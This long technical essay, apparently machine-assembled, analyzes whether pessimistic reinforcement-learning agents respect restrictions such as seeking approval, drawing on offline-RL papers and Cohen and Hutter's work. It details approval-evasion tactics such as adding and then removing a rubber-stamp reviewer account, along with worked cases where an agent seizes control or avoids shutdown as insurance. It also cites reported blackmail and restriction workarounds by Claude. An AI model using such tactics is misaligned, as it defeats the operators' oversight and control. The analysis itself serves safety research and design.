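Eisenstein and colleagues worked at Google DeepMind and Google Research when they did this study, so at least one leading laboratory has studied reward-model ensembles closely. Their ensembles used models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the paper does not describe how Google trains its products. None of the studies above reports that a leading laboratory has trained a released model with an ensemble penalty or chi-squared sampling, but research papers are weak evidence about what laboratories do in practice. According to Huang and colleagues, developers of frontier models widely use best-of-N and similar methods after pretraining, so these models are exposed to the problem that the penalties address.

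### Rewards from automatic checks

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a program that runs tests on code, checks a proof or compares a final answer with the correct one. This removes most of the uncertainty described so far, because five copies of a test suite give the same result, leaving no disagreement to penalize. The remaining error is the difference between passing the check and doing what the designers wanted.

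Suppose one sampled program in 100 solves a problem, and one in 10,000 passes the tests by a trick, such as recognizing the test inputs. Both kinds get full marks, so a sampler that picks at random among passing programs picks a trick about 1 percent of the time, however many samples it draws. But if only one program in a million solves the problem and tricks are as common as before, 99 percent of the passing programs are tricks. Reinforcement learning on that reward would mostly teach the trick. Exploitation of the tests therefore worsens as problems get harder, rather than as the search gets larger, as it does with a reward model.

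Using the lowest score or penalizing variance would not help, because the trick gets a perfect score from the check with no variance. Chi-squared sampling limits how far it raises the probability of rare programs, but the same limit applies to correct solutions. With $\beta = 0.01$, it would return a trick about 1 percent of the time, a correct solution about 0.01 percent of the time, and a failing program otherwise.

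Inverse reward design fits this case better, because an agent using it can be uncertain about what a check means even when the result is exact. Passing the tests and having working code are like the two sensors that agreed on Alice's training map. If they always went together in the situations the designers had in mind, the agent can't tell from the choice of tests as the reward which of the two the designers wanted. A pessimistic agent would then look for a program that does well on both. To do this, it would need to know which situations the designers had in mind and include "the code works" among the rewards it considers. It would also need its own way to judge whether code works, and it could exploit an error in that judgment in the same way.

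## Whether untested actions are where the workarounds lie

Pessimism lowers an action's score because the agent has little evidence about it, whether or not the action breaks a rule. It therefore protects a restriction only if the agent also has little evidence about the workarounds. (Many harmless actions are untested too, but that affects what the caution costs, not whether it works.)

### Why workarounds should be rare in the data

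Designers mostly record the conduct they want. A company that trains an agent on its employees' work will have thousands of examples of people seeking approval and few of people evading it, and it can delete the violations it recognizes. Workarounds that nobody has thought of would surprise designers most, and they are unlikely to appear in records of what people did.

An effective restriction leaves few successful workarounds in the data. If a check stops nearly every attempt to skip approval, the records contain few completed skips and little evidence about what follows one. When a restriction often fails, the records contain many examples of how to get around it.

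### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Some experiments suggest that staying near the data can keep an agent well behaved even when its reward is useless. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on recordings in which they had replaced every reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. One task was the hopping robot, which should move forward quickly without falling. The true reward includes a bonus for every step the robot stays up, so under the negated reward it would normally score higher by falling at once.

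The table lists scores for ATAC, which trains the policy against an adversary searching for pessimistic value estimates that fit the data. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100.

| Recordings | Average in the data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot, mediocre policy | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopping robot, many policies | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
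| Running robot, mediocre and expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| Walking robot, expert | 107 | 108 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 |

On the mediocre hopping data, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true reward. Li and colleagues also used 15 robot-arm tasks. In one, peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 92 percent of the time with the negated reward and 82 percent with the true one, while imitation succeeded 58 percent.

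Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic agent assumes that whatever lies outside the data is terrible, so it rates a policy poorly if the policy will leave the data at *any* later step. With enough pessimism, the agent approximately solves

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi \text{ never leaving the recorded states and actions},$$

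where $\tilde r$ is the wrong reward. A recording of the hopping robot stops when the robot falls, and the researchers deleted the falls themselves from the data with wrong rewards. An agent that wants to stay within the data for long therefore has to stay upright. Imitation has no such foresight. It copies recorded actions one at a time, including those that lead to a fall a few steps later.

The approval agent could benefit in the same way. Suppose supervisors end a run whenever an agent tries to skip approval, and designers delete the attempt from the records. Every long record then contains only approved work. An agent that avoids actions missing from the records will seek approval even if a mistake in its reward function scores skipping approval higher.

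### What the data had to contain

The theorem behind this explanation assumes that any policy that stays within the data and scores well on the wrong reward is also nearly as good as the best policy under the true reward. That is much of what designers would like to know. The assumption can fail if the data contain a workaround that scores well on the wrong reward.

It failed to some degree in two rows of the table. The recordings from many policies show the hopping robot staying up in more ways, some of them poor, so staying up was no longer enough for a high score. The running robot's recordings all last 1,000 steps however well it runs, and every wrong reward did worse than imitation there. Li and colleagues conclude that more diverse data can make an agent *more* sensitive to mistakes in its reward.

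Deleting the falls also mattered in principle, because if they had stayed in as a recorded ending, an agent could have fallen without leaving the data. This complicates Cohen's proposal to train on examples in which every recorded lie led to the lowest reward. Such examples teach an agent to avoid lying only if the reward is right. Otherwise, they just make lying a tested action. Whether designers should include failed workarounds in the data therefore depends on how much they trust the reward.

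The researchers used the true score to tune the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, which someone who had only the wrong reward couldn't do. The results also varied between methods. On mediocre recordings of the walking robot, CQL's score fell from 81 with the true reward to between 1 and 15 with the wrong ones. But after the falls were deleted, it scored only 2 even with the true reward, so the deletion seems to explain most of the drop.

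Another of their experiments, which comes closer to a restriction, used 16 simulated tasks in which a robot incurs a cost for unsafe behavior. Li and colleagues deleted every recorded step with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest, without giving it any information about safety. ATAC stayed within the cost limit on nine tasks, compared with seven for the best specialized safety method for each task. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, however, its costs were roughly three to six times the limit. Deleting the violations is an easy precaution that often helps, but an agent trained on the remaining data can still commit them.

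### Workarounds that are already in the data

Designers have much less control over what a language model is trained on. Its training text includes guides to getting past paywalls, accounts of employees who fooled auditors, and stories about machines that escape their makers. A workaround may therefore be familiar to the model even if nobody has trained it to carry one out.

Models can learn misconduct from text. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic believes that the original source of its model Claude's blackmail in tests was internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Evading a check is a different kind of misconduct, but a model could learn it from text too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude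 worked around restrictions, but this does not show that the actions were unfamiliar to the model.

Whether a workaround of this kind counts as untested depends on the method. A KL penalty measures how unlikely an action is under the base model. Suppose the base model would try a particular workaround on one task in 5,000, but on one in 50 when someone has just refused its request for approval. The penalty for always using the workaround is 8.5 nats in the first situation but only 3.9 in the second, so it is weaker when the restriction is in the agent's way.

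A lower confidence bound based on rewards the agent has earned would treat the same workaround as untested, because the agent has only read about it, not tried it. But a capable agent has to generalize from text to do its ordinary work, and a clear explanation of why the workaround works should make it less uncertain about the effects. It may still be uncertain whether the designers would mind, and only pessimism about the reward addresses that uncertainty.

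If the data contain many successful workarounds, the survival instinct works against the designers. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling with a different reward may not easily correct a bias in the data. If supervisors' checks interrupted honest runs, and runs that evaded the checks lasted longer, a sufficiently pessimistic agent might prefer to evade checks even if its reward function penalized doing so.

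### Familiar steps in a new combination

Because coverage applies to single steps, a policy can be well covered although nobody has ever carried out its steps in that order.

Suppose the approval agent maintains the list of reviewers. It has edited the list 50 times as staff came and went, and has submitted work 400 times. It now adds an account that approves everything, submits its work, and removes the account. If the work is certain to pass, the reward is 1.00. With a penalty of $1/\sqrt N$ at each step, the agent subtracts 0.14 for each of the two edits and 0.05 for the submission, so the trick scores 0.67. Honest submission scores 0.65, so the pessimistic agent chooses the trick. If the agent counted the three steps as one action that it had tried at most once, the penalty would be at least 1 and the trick would score zero or less.

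| Novelty measured by | The reviewer trick looks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | Familiar | Misses harmful combinations |
| Whole sequence | New | Nearly everything else looks new too |
| Effect | New, if the agent tracks who chose the reviewer | Depends on how the agent describes effects |

Measuring whole sequences is impractical for long tasks, because there are so many possible sequences that any set of records misses nearly all of them. An agent that avoided every new sequence could hardly work at all.

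Sequences carry information that isolated steps lack. Che lists a class of problems that no algorithm can solve with a reasonable amount of data when the records are separate steps, but that become solvable when the records are complete runs. That result concerns learning good policies and doesn't provide a way to recognize a dangerous combination of steps.

Judging novelty by an action's effects seems closest to what designers want, since it lets the agent use a new method to reach a familiar result. But the workaround's effect is also familiar if the agent describes it as "approved work on the server". The description has to include whether the review was independent, and designers who could specify every such detail would have less need of pessimism. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events can cover steps, sequences and effects, but it requires more pessimism for events with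 longer descriptions.

Practical methods mostly work at the level of individual steps, as the wrong-reward experiments illustrate. In recordings of random movements, the hopping robot stayed up for an average of 22 steps. ATAC, trained on those recordings with the negated reward, kept it up for an average of 959 steps out of a possible 1,000 by piecing together behavior that the data hardly contained. The designers wanted this behavior, but nothing in the method prevents an agent from assembling a workaround in the same way.

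### Uncertainty estimates that are confidently wrong

A pessimistic agent can only penalize uncertainty that it detects. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) estimates this uncertainty in a common way, by how much several models trained on the same data disagree. In a simple test with two options, the data covered only one. The models disagreed about ten times as much on the other, so a large enough penalty always kept the agent on the familiar option.

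With only two options, little in the data made the models agree about the one they had never seen. Models are more likely to agree when an untested action looks like an extension of tested ones. Suppose the approval agent has made changes of 1 to 10 lines without approval, and these earned about 0.70 whatever their size. Its models all fit a nearly flat line, with slopes that differ by 0.001 per line of code, so their predictions for a change of 100 lines differ by only about 0.1. If changes that large usually break the server and earn nothing, the models overestimate their value by about 0.70, which is seven times the disagreement. Subtracting three times the disagreement as a penalty would still leave a score of about 0.40.

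Such agreement occurs in practice. Kumar and colleagues found that even the lowest estimate from twenty Q-functions could be far too high, and reward models with shared training can share their errors. The models of the large change all rest on the assumption that the pattern in the small changes continues, and no amount of data on small changes would show whether it does.

These failures matter more when the agent searches through many workarounds. Suppose the uncertainty estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the danger in any given workaround, independently of the others. An agent that considers 5,000 workarounds then has a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one whose danger the estimate misses. Only those workarounds keep their high scores, so the optimizer's curse applies to the penalty too.

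Long plans add another source of error. Ni and colleagues note that a model's errors compound as it simulates further ahead, and they stop a simulation when disagreement between models exceeds a threshold. This helps when the simulation drifts into unfamiliar states, but it can miss a single mistake followed by a return to familiar ones. For example, if the models wrongly predict that nobody will notice the edited reviewer list, the rest of the simulation is ordinary approved work, about which they agree. If each step has a 1 percent chance of a mistake that disagreement doesn't reveal, about 40 percent of 50-step simulations contain at least one.

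### Drastic action as insurance

Even with a perfect estimate of uncertainty, a pessimistic agent may not always favor restraint, because it also considers the worst case for its usual actions. If some plausible model predicts that ordinary work will end badly, the agent may prefer to seize control to prevent that.

Suppose the agent has to commit to carrying on as usual or seizing control, and considers four models:

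| Model | Weight | Carry on | Seize control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the operators are satisfied | 0.970 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B: the operators will soon shut the agent down | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| C: seizing control fails and ends all reward | 0.009 | 0.70 | 0 |
| D: carrying on ends all reward | 0.001 | 0 | 0.40 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward carries on, because carrying on is worth 0.69 on average and seizing control is worth 0.59. A pessimist's choice depends on $\beta$, the share of its belief that the top models it considers must together exceed. When $\beta$ is 0.95, it considers only A and carries on. At 0.98 it adds B, which makes the worst case 0.10 for carrying on and 0.40 for seizing control, so it seizes control. At 0.995 it adds C and carries on again. At 0.9995 both options have a worst case of zero, and Cohen and Hutter's agent would defer to its mentor.

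In this example, moderate pessimism causes a takeover that an ordinary maximizer would not attempt. More pessimism reverses the choice, because drastic action has a bad worst case too. If the mentor has never seized control, the theorem about unprecedented events implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably keep a model like C in its set. A commenter on Cohen's post about the agent calls it an interesting sort of conservative that won't take extreme action even in extreme circumstances.

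Cohen's own argument against takeover relies on the usual course being safe. The post assumes that the mentor's demonstrations have made all the top models roughly accurate about the effects of normal actions. If those effects are good, models such as B and D are ruled out, and the agent has nothing to insure against. Good effects are plausible for an agent whose ordinary work reliably earns high reward, but less plausible for one that has good reason to expect its operators to replace it, if replacement would end its reward.

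The insurance motive is also stronger for modest steps than for an outright takeover. System administrators routinely make backup copies and extend their own access to servers, and an agent may have plenty of evidence that these steps work. Model C then has little support, though each step gives the agent a little more protection from its operators.

An agent can also get around the bad worst case by choosing between actions at random. With models A, B and C in its set, it can guarantee itself an expected value of 0.28 by seizing control with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise carrying on, compared with 0.10 for always carrying on. Randomizing hedges between B and C, which raises the worst-case value that max-min maximizes. Designers who rely on model C should therefore make the agent commit to one option.

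The designers could instead have the agent maximize its worst-case advantage over a reference policy. If the reference policy is to carry on, seizing control is 0.30 better in model B but 0.10 worse in model A. Its worst-case advantage is negative at every level of pessimism, and remains negative if the agent seizes control with a probability of 60 percent. The agent would seize control only if doing so were better than carrying on in every plausible model. This looks like the better protection of the two, as long as the designers choose an acceptable reference policy and model A stays plausible.

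The way designers record shutdowns may also matter. The hopping robot learned to stay up because its recordings stopped when it fell. If an agent's records stop whenever its operators shut it down, the same survival instinct could teach it to avoid being shut down. In their robot-arm experiments, Li and colleagues marked a completed task as a final state, which let the agent reach the end of a run without leaving the data. Designers could record ordinary shutdowns in the same way, with a value no worse than that of continuing to work, so that a shutdown would no longer be a bad outcome for the agent to avoid.

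## What conservatism costs

A pessimistic agent rejects harmless improvements as well as workarounds, because it has little evidence about either. The loss is easiest to calculate when the agent has only two options.

### The option nobody tried

Ni and colleagues tested agents on a two-armed slot machine, with 100 pulls that each pay 1 or nothing. The agent starts with records of only one arm, which pays half the time. A heavily penalized agent never leaves that arm, even if the other would have paid every time. An agent without a penalty briefly tries the unseen arm and then settles on whichever looks better. It earned slightly less than the penalized agent when the unseen arm was worse and clearly more when it was better.

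The possible gain has a simple upper bound. Let the unseen arm's average payment $p$ be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. An agent that learned $p$ immediately would switch only if $p$ exceeded 0.5, so its average gain per round would be

$$\int_{0.5}^{1}(p-0.5)\,dp = 0.125,$$

or 12.5 over 100 rounds. A real agent has to learn $p$ from wins and losses. If it pulls the unseen arm nine times and then keeps the arm with the higher estimate, it gains about 10.3. The nine trials cost nothing on average, because before any evidence comes in, the unseen arm is also worth 0.5.

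Now suppose the first trial has a small chance $q$ of losing 1,000. The expected loss is $1{,}000q$, so refusing the trial is better once $q$ exceeds about 1.25 percent. If every pull carries this risk, the threshold is much lower. The unseen arm can beat the known one by at most 0.5 per round, so a chance of loss above 0.05 percent per pull makes it the worse choice even if it always yields a reward.

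The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. If the disaster only ended all reward, the agent would lose about 50 over 100 rounds, and a neutral agent could accept up to a 20 percent chance of it. If designers think a breach is much worse than a useless agent, a penalty of zero reward doesn't reflect that.

A neutral agent that knew the chance of harm was 1.25 percent would also refuse. Pessimism helps when the agent doesn't know that chance. An agent would need about 240 safe trials to be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 1.25 percent, and an agent with no trials can rely only on its prior assumptions.

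### Removing the penalty from a full-scale agent

Ni and colleagues extended the neutral approach to simulated robots with a method called NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian". They train $N=100$ models of the environment on the records and look for the policy with the highest average return across them:

$$\max_\pi\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} J(\pi,m_n).$$

One alternative to the max-min rule maximizes the average value across models instead of the minimum. Each simulated run uses one model from start to finish, and the agent remembers the run so far, so it can learn to try something, infer which kind of environment it is in, and adjust.

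Without a penalty, something else has to control overestimation. NEUBAY does this with long simulations. After $H$ simulated steps, the target for a value estimate is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j \hat r_{t+j+1} + \gamma^H Q(\hat h_{t+H},\hat a_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat r$ is a simulated reward and $\hat h$ is the simulated history. The Q-function, where overestimates accumulate, enters only through the last term. With a discount factor of 0.99, that term has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.05 after 300. NEUBAY's simulations routinely last 64 to 512 steps. They stop early if the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the records, so the method still uses uncertainty to decide how far to trust its models.

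Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets. It achieved the best average score yet on 7 of them, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Pessimistic methods still had the highest average in every group:

| Datasets | Number | NEUBAY | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, hopping and walking robots (D4RL) | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| The same robots, narrower data (NeoRL) | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
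| Robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the hand and maze tasks, the last column includes only methods that learn a model of the environment. CQL, now an old method, averaged 61.6 on the first group.

NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets (such as recordings of random movements), 5 of the 7 with medium quality and moderately broad coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with medium quality and narrow coverage. Some of its gains were large. On recordings of an imitator that manipulates a pen, it raised the best score from 74.1 to 91.3.

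Comparisons between methods mix the effect of pessimism with many other differences in design. To isolate it, Ni and colleagues put an uncertainty penalty back into NEUBAY and left everything else unchanged:

| Penalty strength | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Robotic hand | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
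| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The last two columns omit tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. On the D4RL robots, a mild penalty had almost no effect on the score, and the strongest reduced it by more than a quarter. In the mazes, even the mildest penalty reduced the score drastically, so the best pessimistic method's lead there probably doesn't come from a penalty of this kind. The comparison somewhat favors the neutral version, because the researchers had chosen the other settings to suit it.

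Results also varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On recordings of a mediocre hopping policy, the right penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. Heavy penalties significantly lowered scores on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets but had little effect on recordings that mixed mediocre and expert behavior. This fits the theory of coverage, in which a pessimistic agent loses little if the records already contain a good policy. A company's thousands of examples of competent, approved work are closer to the mixed recordings than to the random ones, so caution should reduce an agent's performance less there, at least on the kinds of work recorded.

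### What the scores leave out

None of these 33 datasets contains a restriction that an agent could bypass. A robot that falls over loses reward, and the next run starts with an undamaged robot. The scores therefore measure how much reward the agent gives up through caution, but not how much harm it avoids.

By the same arithmetic as in the slot-machine example, NEUBAY's gain of 17.2 points on the pen recordings would vanish if more than 1.7 percent of runs caused additional harm worth 1,000 points. Nothing in the benchmark could cause such harm, so its scores don't reflect whether a method takes dangerous chances.

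NEUBAY's advantage in the two-armed test also comes from trying the unseen option after deployment. If that option is skipping approval, the agent learns what reward skipping brings by doing it. It remembers only the current run, so it may skip approval again in every new one. At a 1.25 percent chance of disaster per run, a thousand runs would produce about 12 disasters. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings that permit this kind of adaptation and suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

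The scores bear indirectly on safety, since developers have more reason to remove a penalty if it greatly reduces performance. To measure the safety benefit directly, researchers would need a task with a restriction and a way around it. The workaround would have to be missing from the records, earn high reward and cause harm that the reward doesn't count. Researchers could then count breaches and measure lost reward at each penalty strength. Li and colleagues' tasks, which penalize unsafe behavior, are closer to this than the standard benchmarks, but their agents had no restriction to get around.

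### An early failure of extreme pessimism

Researchers noticed the cost of worst-case rules long before these benchmarks existed. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method that Matthias Heger proposed in 1994. It updates the estimate for an action by

$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big\{\hat Q(s,a),\; r+\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big\}.$$

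The estimate can fall but never rise, so it eventually reflects the worst result the agent has encountered. Heger's example shows the appeal of this worst-case rule. One policy earns 311 on average but may earn only 44, while another always earns 310, and both also earn the same small amount later. The rule chooses the second policy, giving up one point on average to avoid the risk of earning only 44.

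Chris Gaskett tested the method in 2003 in a simulated world with a cliff, where the results of actions were partly random. According to Cohen and Hutter's summary, he found that such extreme pessimism does more harm than good. When results are random, almost any action will eventually have a bad one, which permanently lowers the method's estimate of that action's value.

Heger's rule, which judges an action by its worst recorded reward, can even favor untested actions. If single rewards for approved work scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the worst of 400 will be about −0.19. An agent that has skipped approval only once, and earned 0.80, will therefore skip it again. The rule penalizes actions for random variation in their rewards, and this penalty tends to grow as the agent repeats an action and records more low rewards. A lower confidence bound instead penalizes uncertainty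 about an action's value, which shrinks with experience. Gaskett's result is therefore a strong warning against pessimism about random variation, but a much weaker one against pessimism about uncertainty.

Gaskett's remedy was a milder rule, which assumes that at each future step the agent will take the worst available action with some probability and the best one otherwise. If that probability is 10 percent, and the best action in the next state is worth 0.70 and the worst is worth zero, the agent values that state at 0.63. The agent then keeps some distance from the cliff without treating a fall as certain.

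### Paralysis and the price of a mentor

An agent can also be too pessimistic about what it doesn't know. At the highest pessimism setting in the earlier example, Cohen and Hutter's agent treated every action as possibly disastrous, and without a mentor it would have had no basis for choosing.

In the slot-machine example, an agent that never tries the unseen arm gives up at most 0.125 per round on average. An agent too pessimistic to pull either arm gives up 0.5, four times as much. If people depend on its work, stopping may also harm them.

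A mentor keeps the agent from becoming paralyzed but has to be paid. Under the assumptions used earlier, Cohen and Hutter's agent might defer to its mentor for its first 300,000 steps. At a minute per decision, that is 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, during which the designers would be paying for both the agent and the person it was supposed to replace.

In return, the designers get a guarantee that the agent will perform at the mentor's level. If the mentor always pulls the known arm, an agent that earns 0.5 per round forever satisfies this guarantee, however good the other arm is. Cohen and Hutter describe the strongest form of optimality achievable in general environments as an open problem.

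### Why a guarantee of optimality is dangerous

One might want a stronger promise, that the agent will eventually do as well as anything could. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent can keep this promise only by exploring recklessly. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

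$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big] = 0$$

with probability 1, where $V^*$ is the value of the best policy from the agent's current situation. This is a fairly modest demand in one respect. Like the guarantee of matching a mentor, it holds even for an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap.

The proof assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches the maximum. Suppose the agent skips approval only ten times, despite having endless opportunities. There is a computable environment that matches the real one until the eleventh skip, after which every reward is the maximum. In that environment the agent would see the same things and make the same choices, so it would never reach heaven. An agent that is optimal in *every* computable environment cannot allow this, so it must skip an eleventh time, by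 the same argument a twelfth, and so on.

Cohen and Hutter's proof about precedents relies on the opposite kind of environment, where reward ends after an unprecedented event. Given the same evidence, the pessimist avoids the event because it might lead to hell, while the agent with guaranteed optimality has to try it because it might lead to heaven.

The agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one such course destroys the agent with probability $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ attempts is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 37 percent after 100 attempts and less than 1 percent after 500. The agent escapes destruction only if it eventually loses the ability to cause its own destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The theorem covers any event, so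 it also implies that the agent either breaches a given restriction or eventually becomes unable to.

This is a strong case against demanding guaranteed optimality, but it doesn't show that every neutral agent is doomed. Cohen and colleagues give an example of one that stops exploring. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action has a 50 percent chance of never giving a reward; otherwise, it gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.50 to about 0.59. If it still gives no reward at step 100, the chance that it ever will is less than 1 percent, and another attempt would lower the agent's expected value to at most 0.46. The agent therefore stops trying the second action and may miss the higher reward.

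An agent of this kind balances learning against danger according to its prior beliefs, which can be wrong. In the post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen argues that it will handle this trade-off better than an agent with guaranteed optimality but may still choose badly. A commenter objected that people don't need to explore so exhaustively, because they know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow. Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic doubts still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. Cohen advises leaving exploration to a person or another trusted agent.

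Mentee, an agent proposed by Cohen and colleagues, leaves exploration to a mentor without using worst-case reasoning. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's actions, and otherwise it maximizes expected reward. It still has the long-run guarantee of matching its mentor. In a simple simulated environment with permanent mistakes, it outperformed both a weak mentor and agents with guaranteed optimality. An agent therefore does not need to be pessimistic to leave exploration to a mentor. But because Mentee acts on its average estimate, it may still use a workaround that it expects to earn more reward.

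### Making caution cheaper

The most direct way to lose less value to pessimism is to be pessimistic about fewer things. *Safety cases for Pessimism* gives the example of an agent that assumes the worst about whether it is telling a lie but stays neutral about whether God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. In the approval example, the agent could assume the worst about whether an action evades review and average over everything else. Suppose a new reviewer is worth 0.80 on average but might be worth only 0.40, while the usual one is worth 0.70. A fully pessimistic agent would avoid the new reviewer, but the selective agent would use them and still refuse to skip approval, because the designers might mind.

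With selective pessimism, designers have to specify the question the agent should be pessimistic about, such as whether an action evades review, but they don't have to list every action that does. If one plausible interpretation of their examples counts splitting a job into small pieces as evading review, the agent avoids splitting. If none of the interpretations it considers counts splitting as evasion, this approach offers no protection. The agent is also neutral about any harm that the chosen question doesn't cover.

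Cohen applies the same idea to a puzzle that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. An AI system guards a diamond, and people see only a video feed. They train a second model, called a reporter, to answer whether the diamond is still there. The reporter may learn to answer from the AI's own information, or to give the answer that a person watching the video would believe. These answers differ if a thief tampers with the camera. Cohen proposes using many plausible reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports the diamond missing. This works if at least one answers from the AI's information, but it also makes false alarms more frequent. If each of ten reporters gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, the group does so almost 10 percent of the time.

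Designers can also try to make the harmful hypotheses more complicated, so that the agent needs less pessimism to keep the protective ones in its set. In the keyboard example, the two hypotheses differed by 20 bits, so the agent could ignore only about a millionth of its belief. If a change in training added 10 bits to the keyboard hypothesis, the agent could ignore about a thousandth. Many far-fetched disasters would then drop out of the set, so the agent could take the ferry.

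Adjusting the penalty to the data works well in the benchmarks, but the usual method is unsuitable for enforcing restrictions. Ni and colleagues, like most researchers who use these benchmarks, chose settings by running the finished policies in the true environment. Designers who did the same with an agent that must seek approval would find out that a penalty was too weak when the agent skipped approval. Kim and Oh report that their method works across many settings, which would reduce the need for such trials. But they measured performance, and the range of settings that gives high reward may not be the one that prevents a breach.

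*Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that learns the pessimism penalty along with the value estimates, to counteract overestimation without making the estimates too low. That is the right aim for maximizing reward. But a designer who wants an agent to keep asking for approval may want the estimate for skipping it to be too low, because an accurate estimate favors skipping if that really does earn more measured reward.

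More demonstrations let the agent adopt more improvements without weakening the rule. Under the simple $1/\sqrt N$ penalty, an option worth 0.80 needs about 45 uses to overtake the usual one, so mentors could introduce a hundred harmless improvements of that value with 4,500 demonstrations, or 75 hours at a minute each. Cohen and Hutter's agent would need 5,000 hours because it has to rule out every elaborate disaster that fits the records, which the simple penalty doesn't require. The workarounds stay untested as long as the mentors don't demonstrate them and the agent doesn't treat them as similar to the improvements. If no mentor can demonstrate an improvement, the designers have to go without it or let the agent try it in a simulation or somewhere else where failure does no lasting harm.

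## Whether pessimism survives learning and further training

Each time someone tries a workaround and the result is recorded, the penalty a pessimistic agent applies to it for being untested shrinks a little. The agent can therefore lose its restraint even if nobody decides to make it bolder and it has no reason of its own to change.

### How the penalty wears off

Under the simple penalty of $1/\sqrt{N}$, approved work scores 0.65 after 400 trials. If skipping approval keeps averaging 0.80, its score passes 0.65 after 45 trials, and the agent starts to skip. With an average of 0.72, the switch takes 205 trials. If the agent keeps sending work for approval, the score for approved work rises toward its average of 0.70. Skipping then needs up to about 100 trials at an average of 0.80, or about 2,500 at 0.72. More approved work delays the switch but cannot prevent it if skipping earns more.

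A pessimistic agent doesn't gather these trials itself. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) analyzes an agent that starts with records of several slot machines and then keeps playing. If the agent always picks the machine with the highest lower confidence bound, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because it may never try a good machine that the records cover poorly. An optimistic agent's worst-case loss grows only with the square root of the number of rounds.

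But an agent can still end up skipping approval without choosing to, because many training methods force it to act at random now and then. If it does so on 1 percent of its tasks, choosing each of the two options with equal probability, its estimated value for skipping approval overtakes its estimate for seeking approval after about 17,000 tasks. A thousand copies that pool their records reach that point after about 17 tasks each. An accident can have the same effect, for example if the approval server fails for an afternoon and 45 pieces of work go out unreviewed.

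The agent may not need to try the workaround at all, because experience with one action lowers the penalty on others that share its features. If a company exempts spelling corrections from approval and the agent's features do not distinguish these from other changes, 45 exempt corrections lower the penalty on skipping approval as much as 45 actual skips would.

CQL's penalty depends on how common an action is in the data, so it can wear off through retraining even if the estimated rewards and the penalty strength $\alpha$ stay the same. In the earlier example, skips made up 2 percent of the records, and with $\alpha = 0.01$ the agent skipped 12 percent of the time. If the designers train a second version only on the first version's records, skips are now 12 percent of the data, and the second version skips 64 percent of the time. The third always skips. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first version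 skips only 3 percent of the time, but the tenth still skips 62 percent of the time. Designers can stop this drift by always measuring departures from the original records.

### After the first precedent

Cohen and Hutter's agent can lose its protection against an event after the event has happened once, whether the mentor, the agent or an accident caused it. Their theorem covers an event only until it happens. The first reward afterward rules out the simplest model that predicted disaster, so only models with longer descriptions may still deter the agent from causing the event.

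Those models also lose their influence if skipping approval becomes routine. By the result that Cohen and Hutter use to prove mentor-level performance, the top models' predictions then converge to the truth for any $\beta$ below 1. The worst-case estimate for skipping therefore approaches its true value. The agent can stay pessimistic only about things that neither it nor the mentor keeps doing. A rule that should still hold after its first violation needs some other support, such as an outright prohibition.

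### Safe actions and hidden harm

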